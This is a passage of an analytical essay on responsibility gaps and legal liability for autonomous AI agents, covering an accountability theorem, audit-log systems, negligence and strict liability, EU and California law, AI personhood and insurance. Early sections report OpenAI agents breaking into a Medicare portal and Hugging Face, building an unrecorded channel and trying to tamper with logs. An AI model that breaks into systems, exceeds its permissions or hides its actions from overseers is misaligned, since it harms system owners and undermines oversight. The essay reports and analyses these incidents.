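Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It retrieved some non-public data from the Medicare portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

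OpenAI had discovered this by 12 August, while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and then used an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for another nine days. The email sounds more like a researcher reporting a flaw than a company admitting to a break-in. In it, OpenAI offered information about a "security vulnerability" and said that "an OpenAI model identified a way" to give the server instructions.

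That could be moral offloading, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a more ordinary explanation at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said staff had seen it as a technical matter, and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts and establish more of the facts first, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Either way, people at OpenAI took 29 days to send the email, and they were responsible for that delay regardless of any theory about learning machines.

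*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon began with an apology and told the hearing, "Our response here was not good enough." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declined to appear. Kwon called the breaches accidental but didn't suggest that the agent should answer for them. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which is sensible but doesn't make a break-in the website owner's fault.

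The breach has led to reviews and plans for new rules, but no known penalties. In October, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. On 23 November, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The government is considering making companies report such incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

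### Were these responsibility gaps?

Matthias's argument depends on several conditions, and neither incident meets them all.

| Matthias's condition | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. | Nobody could have predicted the route, but staff had seen agents get online without permission in May. | Nobody could have predicted the choice of portal, but staff had already seen agents get past restrictions in other runs. |
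| Nobody could have supervised it. | OpenAI had suitable monitors and didn't run them. | The agent ran without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI later found the breach in its own records. |
| It had to make errors in order to learn. | OpenAI was testing the model's abilities. | OpenAI said that it was evaluating the model. |
| Society could not do without it. | The test could have waited for better monitoring. | So could this one. |

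Blame is harder to assign in the Medicare case. OpenAI had told the agents in the July test to break into software, so it was easy to imagine them breaking into the wrong software. It was harder to imagine an agent researching medical spending breaking into anything. If OpenAI had monitored that run and had no earlier warning, there might have been nobody to blame for the first break-in of this kind.

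That excuse would not have lasted long. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Kwon said new alarms had recently let it report another hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Faster reporting is an improvement, but by then OpenAI could hardly have been surprised that its agents broke into systems.

In both incidents, OpenAI trained the model, ran the agents and set the tasks. The florist's case is difficult because the developer, the seller and the user are three different parties, and we can learn little from these incidents about whom to blame in such cases.

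### A proof that accountability must fail

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that when AI agents become autonomous enough, there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility among individuals. They set four requirements for a legitimate division:

1. Only those who affected the outcome have a share.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability that they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
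3. At least one share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The proof is about loops in which people and AI agents respond to each other. In one example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, who sends corrections back to the diagnostic program. Each program gets an autonomy score from 0 to 1. The score is how often the program does things its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

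Let Λ be the lowest autonomy score in a loop of *n* members. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that there are outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. The members' shares of responsibility can then add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), so they can reach 1 only if Λ ≤ 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 in a loop of three. If Λ is 0.7 in that loop, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and nobody can take at least a tenth of the responsibility.

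The last step is simple algebra, but the second requirement is implausible. If a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone on his way home, and he does kill someone, his share of the responsibility could be no more than 0.0001. Almost all of the responsibility would then belong to nobody, even though no AI was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists below their limit, but they assume that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, which is false in the drunk driver's case.

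The fourth requirement treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, a view Kiener and Zimmerman deny, and it assigns part of that total to software. In the medical example, Λ is 0.175, so the doctor can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility for the outcomes in question, and the rest must go to the two programs. It makes no sense to blame a program, so even a division that meets all four requirements leaves some of the blame with nobody.

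The proof also covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop could affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every such loop has outcomes like this, because an outsider's action doesn't change the equations that describe the loop. But an outsider's action can change what goes into those equations. OpenAI's managers weren't exchanging messages with the agents, yet they could probably have prevented the break-in by running the monitors. The theorem doesn't apply to loops made up only of machines, so it has little bearing on agents messaging each other.

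Oddly, the limit also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. This implies that responsibility gets easier to assign as more parties join, which is the opposite of the problem of many hands. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet shown that the model describes real agents.

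### What records can and can't show

Tibebu and Shemtaga are right that keeping records doesn't by itself give anyone more control over a machine, but records can show who had control and how they used it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a system in which every agent and human supervisor signs each message and lists the earlier messages it responds to. The system seals the messages so that anyone can detect later changes. After an accident, investigators could trace the messages back from the harm to the person who gave the first instruction.

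Audita then removes possible causes and reruns events to see whether the harm still happens. If either of two commands alone would have caused the harm, each scores ½. Unlike Tibebu and Shemtaga's shares, these scores don't have to add up to 1. The system also reports separately whether someone had a duty, whether they broke it, and whether breaking it made any difference. In tests based on real robot accidents, it assigned no blame when the harm was a genuine accident, whereas the methods Du and Chen compared it with always assigned blame to someone.

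These guarantees hold only if agents influence each other solely through the recorded messages. The agents in the Hugging Face incident made their own channel. Greenblatt says they also tried to tamper with logs, and OpenAI's staff unintentionally wiped the first message board while repairing the system. Signatures would make tampering easier to detect but would not reveal unrecorded conversations.

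Somebody also has to read the records. Evidence of the Medicare breach sat in OpenAI's files for almost eight weeks. By October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

Whoever holds the records has a lot of power over what others find out. Three independent investigators of the Hugging Face incident, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)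 reports that OpenAI chose the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May fell outside it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which it says could take weeks or months.

Audits can find that someone broke a duty only if the duty was recorded beforehand. If a company never wrote down that staff must monitor every test, an audit might find no breach when a test went unmonitored, even though any careful company would have monitored it. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, suggest that designers, while still planning the software, list who must oversee what. Experts scored the resulting plans higher on six of seven measures of quality, but most participants were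 students and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project.

Even complete records would not settle the florist's case. They could show that she asked for a refund, gave the agent access to her email, and closed a warning after half a second, but somebody would still have to judge whether the warning was clear enough that she should have expected a break-in, and whether she thought of the agent's actions as her own. Du and Chen intend their system to inform this kind of human judgement.

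## Can liability law settle who pays when no one is to blame?

Even if nobody is to blame for what the florist's agent did, her supplier has lost money. The form of liability that applies determines whether a court can make anyone pay for the loss.

### What a victim has to prove

| Form of liability | What the victim has to prove | Must someone have done wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused her harm. | Yes, the defendant |
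| Vicarious liability | Someone the defendant answers for, usually an employee, wronged her in the course of the job. | Yes, but not the defendant |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused her harm. | No |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused her harm. | No |

Negligence is the form of liability closest to ordinary blame. A patient who sues over a missed tumour has to show what a careful developer or hospital would have done differently, such as testing the program on X-rays from portable machines, and she loses if everyone was careful.

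Under vicarious liability, a hospital pays if a doctor it employs carelessly accepts the program's result, even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. But the program isn't an employee. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law treats AI systems as objects, without rights or duties, everywhere it has ruled on the question. An object can't commit a wrong, so its owner can't be vicariously liable for one. A court could instead ask whether a human employee would have been at fault for doing the same thing, which resembles Himmelreich's test for a responsibility gap. That would help a cyclist who was in plain view when a driverless car hit them, but not a patient if the program missed a tumour that no doctor could have seen.

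Strict product liability won't help every victim, because an error doesn't always prove a defect. If a program misses 2 cancers in 100 and good doctors miss 4, a court might decide that the program is as safe as patients are entitled to expect. The patients whose cancers it missed would then receive no compensation under this rule.

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes furthest toward settling who pays when no one is to blame. The owner of a tiger pays if it mauls someone, however strong the cage was. If the same rule covered AI, a claimant would have to prove only that the system caused the harm, though that can still be difficult when a patient might have died anyway.

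### When a precaution costs too much

Suppose each use of an AI system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500,000 loss, so the expected loss is $500 per use. A safety check that costs $300 per use would halve the risk.

| | Cost of the check | Expected loss | Total per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| With the check | $300 | $250 | $550 |

American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent only if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If a $300 check would reduce expected harm from $500 to $250, a firm that leaves it out isn't negligent, and its victims bear the $500. Under strict liability the firm bears the $500 instead, but it still leaves out the check, because adding it would raise the firm's total cost to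 $550.

Strict liability therefore makes nobody safer in this example, but it changes who bears the loss. On average, 1,000 uses lead to one $500,000 loss. The firm can spread this over all its customers by raising its price by $500, which the victim can't do. If it was reasonable to leave out the check, nobody is to blame, but the victim still gets full compensation under strict liability and nothing under negligence.

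The arithmetic doesn't prove that leaving out the check was reasonable. If the $500,000 is the value a court puts on a human life, some people would say the firm should have spent the extra $50 per use.

Strict liability can also affect whether the firm uses the system at all. If each use earns the firm $400 before it pays for any accidents, it will stop using the system, because those payments would leave it with a loss of $100 per use. Under negligence it would carry on. If the check cost only $200, a victim suing for negligence would have to find out that the check existed and show that it was worth the cost. A strictly liable firm has a reason to add the check even if no victim could prove this.

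But liability gives a firm much less reason to be careful if it can't afford to pay. A start-up with only $100,000 can expect to lose $100 per use, not $500. The $200 check would prevent $250 of harm but save the start-up just $50.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU has long had strict liability for defective products, and is now extending it to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts AI systems as products, whether they run on a device or over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

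Many states will probably be late. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 states had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A directive doesn't normally bind private companies until it becomes national law, so victims in those countries may have to rely for a while on 1985 rules written with physical products in mind.

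One passage in the directive addresses the problem Matthias raised. It says that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Under this rule, Sony couldn't avoid paying for a child's injury by showing that its robot dog had taught itself to gallop.

Manufacturers also can't escape liability by listing every possible danger, and they have to allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses in concentration. Under these rules, another person's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes. If the rules had applied to McGee's crash and a court had found the Tesla defective, the plaintiffs could have claimed all of their compensation from Tesla instead of a third. Tesla could then have tried to recover some of the money from McGee.

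The rules on evidence help victims too. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a defect in a complex system would be excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect was likely, without explaining how the AI works. The company can try to rebut the presumption in either case.

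If an agent is defective because of the model inside it, the victim can claim the full amount from either the agent's seller or the model's developer, and leave the two to settle their shares. This largely solves the problem of many hands as far as payment is concerned.

Some victims will still get nothing, because a company isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence is most likely to succeed for types of error that nobody had imagined, where Matthias's argument is also strongest. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product if they can show that the public interest justifies it.

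The directive also covers only death and injury, damage to property, and loss of data, and it excludes property used only for work. It doesn't cover financial loss, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. Neither the florist's supplier trying to recover the payment nor a job applicant rejected by software could use it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

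A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the AI had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* confirms that the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

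The argument has since resumed, partly because of the summer's incidents with AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development as well. Such rules would matter in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, because the product directive compensates only individuals and may not apply to a model its developer hasn't released.

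Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act mainly covers what companies must do before anything goes wrong. Micallef Grimaud (2026) points out in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that liability still depends largely on national law, so even a company that breaks the Act's rules may not have to compensate the people it harms.

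### Can a company say that the AI did it?

In California, by contrast, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't defend themselves in a civil case by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, began as a bill called AB 316. The governor signed it in October 2025, as Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy group EPIC.

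This prevents companies from using moral offloading as a legal defence, but it doesn't make them strictly liable. A victim who sues for negligence still has to prove it, and the defendant can argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The maker of the galloping robot dog can't argue that the dog acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have expected the dog to gallop, which is the stronger part of Matthias's argument.

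The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its analysis of AB 316, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), that courts may struggle with unpredictable systems because traditional rules rely on foreseeability and blameworthiness. The bill leaves those rules in place.

### Should an AI system be a legal person?

If the law treated an AI system as a person, a victim could sue the system itself. The system wouldn't have to be conscious, since companies are legal persons too.

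In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest that a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software, much as courts can arrest and sell a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

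But Alexander and colleagues deny that arresting a ship makes it a legal person. Arrest lets a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown. The casks seized in the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, for example, didn't become legally responsible for anything. If a court can seize wine without treating it as a person, it could presumably seize an agent's money the same way.

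In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026), who runs a project on AI rights, proposes that advanced AI systems operate through their own companies, each under a holding company that people control. He also reports the most serious objection, made by the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, that entities run by algorithms would help people evade responsibility.

The $500,000 example shows how this could happen. Suppose the firm makes its AI system a legal person, gives it $20,000, and keeps the profits. If victims can sue only the system, they can recover at most $20,000, so the firm's expected loss falls from $500 per use to $20. It would then have no financial reason to spend more than $10 per use on halving the risk. It could also tell a victim, correctly as a matter of law, that the system was responsible.

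Brensing would prevent this by making the holding company ultimately liable. But if the victim can sue the holding company, it is unclear what she gains from being able to sue the AI system too. The case for personhood is stronger when an agent has no owner. Even then, it might be simpler to require anyone who launches such an agent to buy insurance first.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

Punishment is much harder to separate from blame than compensation is, because a conviction for a serious crime condemns the offender. Most serious crimes therefore require a guilty mind, such as intent to cause harm or recklessness about it.

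Krook worries about AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people online who don't know what they are taking part in. Suppose the florist asks her agent to find a cheap display stand. The agent hires a man to collect one from outside a nearby shop and falsely tells him that she has bought it. He believes this and takes it. The florist asked for nothing illegal, and the agent has no mind that could be guilty. Nobody has committed theft, so the shop can't expect a criminal court to convict anyone, but it can ask a civil court for the stand back.

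In a related English case, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot in December 2021 that he intended to kill the Queen, and it replied, "That's very wise." Police later found him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence and arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted. Krook argues that a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Chail was still responsible for what he did, but the judge didn't decide whether anyone should be held responsible for the encouragement.

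Krook proposes several new offences, including strict liability for users who take risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability already applies to minor offences such as speeding. But using it to convict the florist of theft would label her a thief for something she didn't choose, which is the unfairness Sparrow feared for commanders. Strict liability may also be unnecessary, because if a risk is common knowledge, a prosecutor could often show that she was reckless or negligent.

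Krook also suggests punishing people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards, which would be fairer because they would be guilty of something they chose to do. But some victims will still want a punishment that no court can fairly impose. Danaher calls this the retribution gap.

### Could insurance encourage offloading?

Firms that have to pay for accidents they aren't to blame for will probably buy insurance. This protects victims of a start-up that couldn't otherwise pay, but it might also make firms less careful. If an insurer charges $500 per use whatever the firm does, a $200 safety check only adds to the firm's costs. The insurer can restore the incentive by taking $250 off the premium for firms that run the check, but only if it can tell how much the check reduces the risk. This is difficult for a new system with no accident data yet.

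Economists call this problem moral hazard. It differs from moral offloading, because a manager who skips the check knowing that the insurer will pay may still regard the decision as entirely her own. But being able to pay for a harm could also change how people think about it. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents at day-care centres in Haifa collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for it. One explanation is that the parents had felt obliged to be on time, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could pay for.

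A manager might similarly come to think that paying the premium settles everything her firm owes its victims. The comparison is loose, though, because the parents knew when they were late and whom they were keeping waiting, while the manager may never hear about a particular victim. The die-roll and donation experiments didn't test whether insurance makes people feel less responsible, since nobody in them was insured.

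The law could reduce this danger by requiring firms to investigate serious harms and explain them to the victims, even after an insurer has paid.
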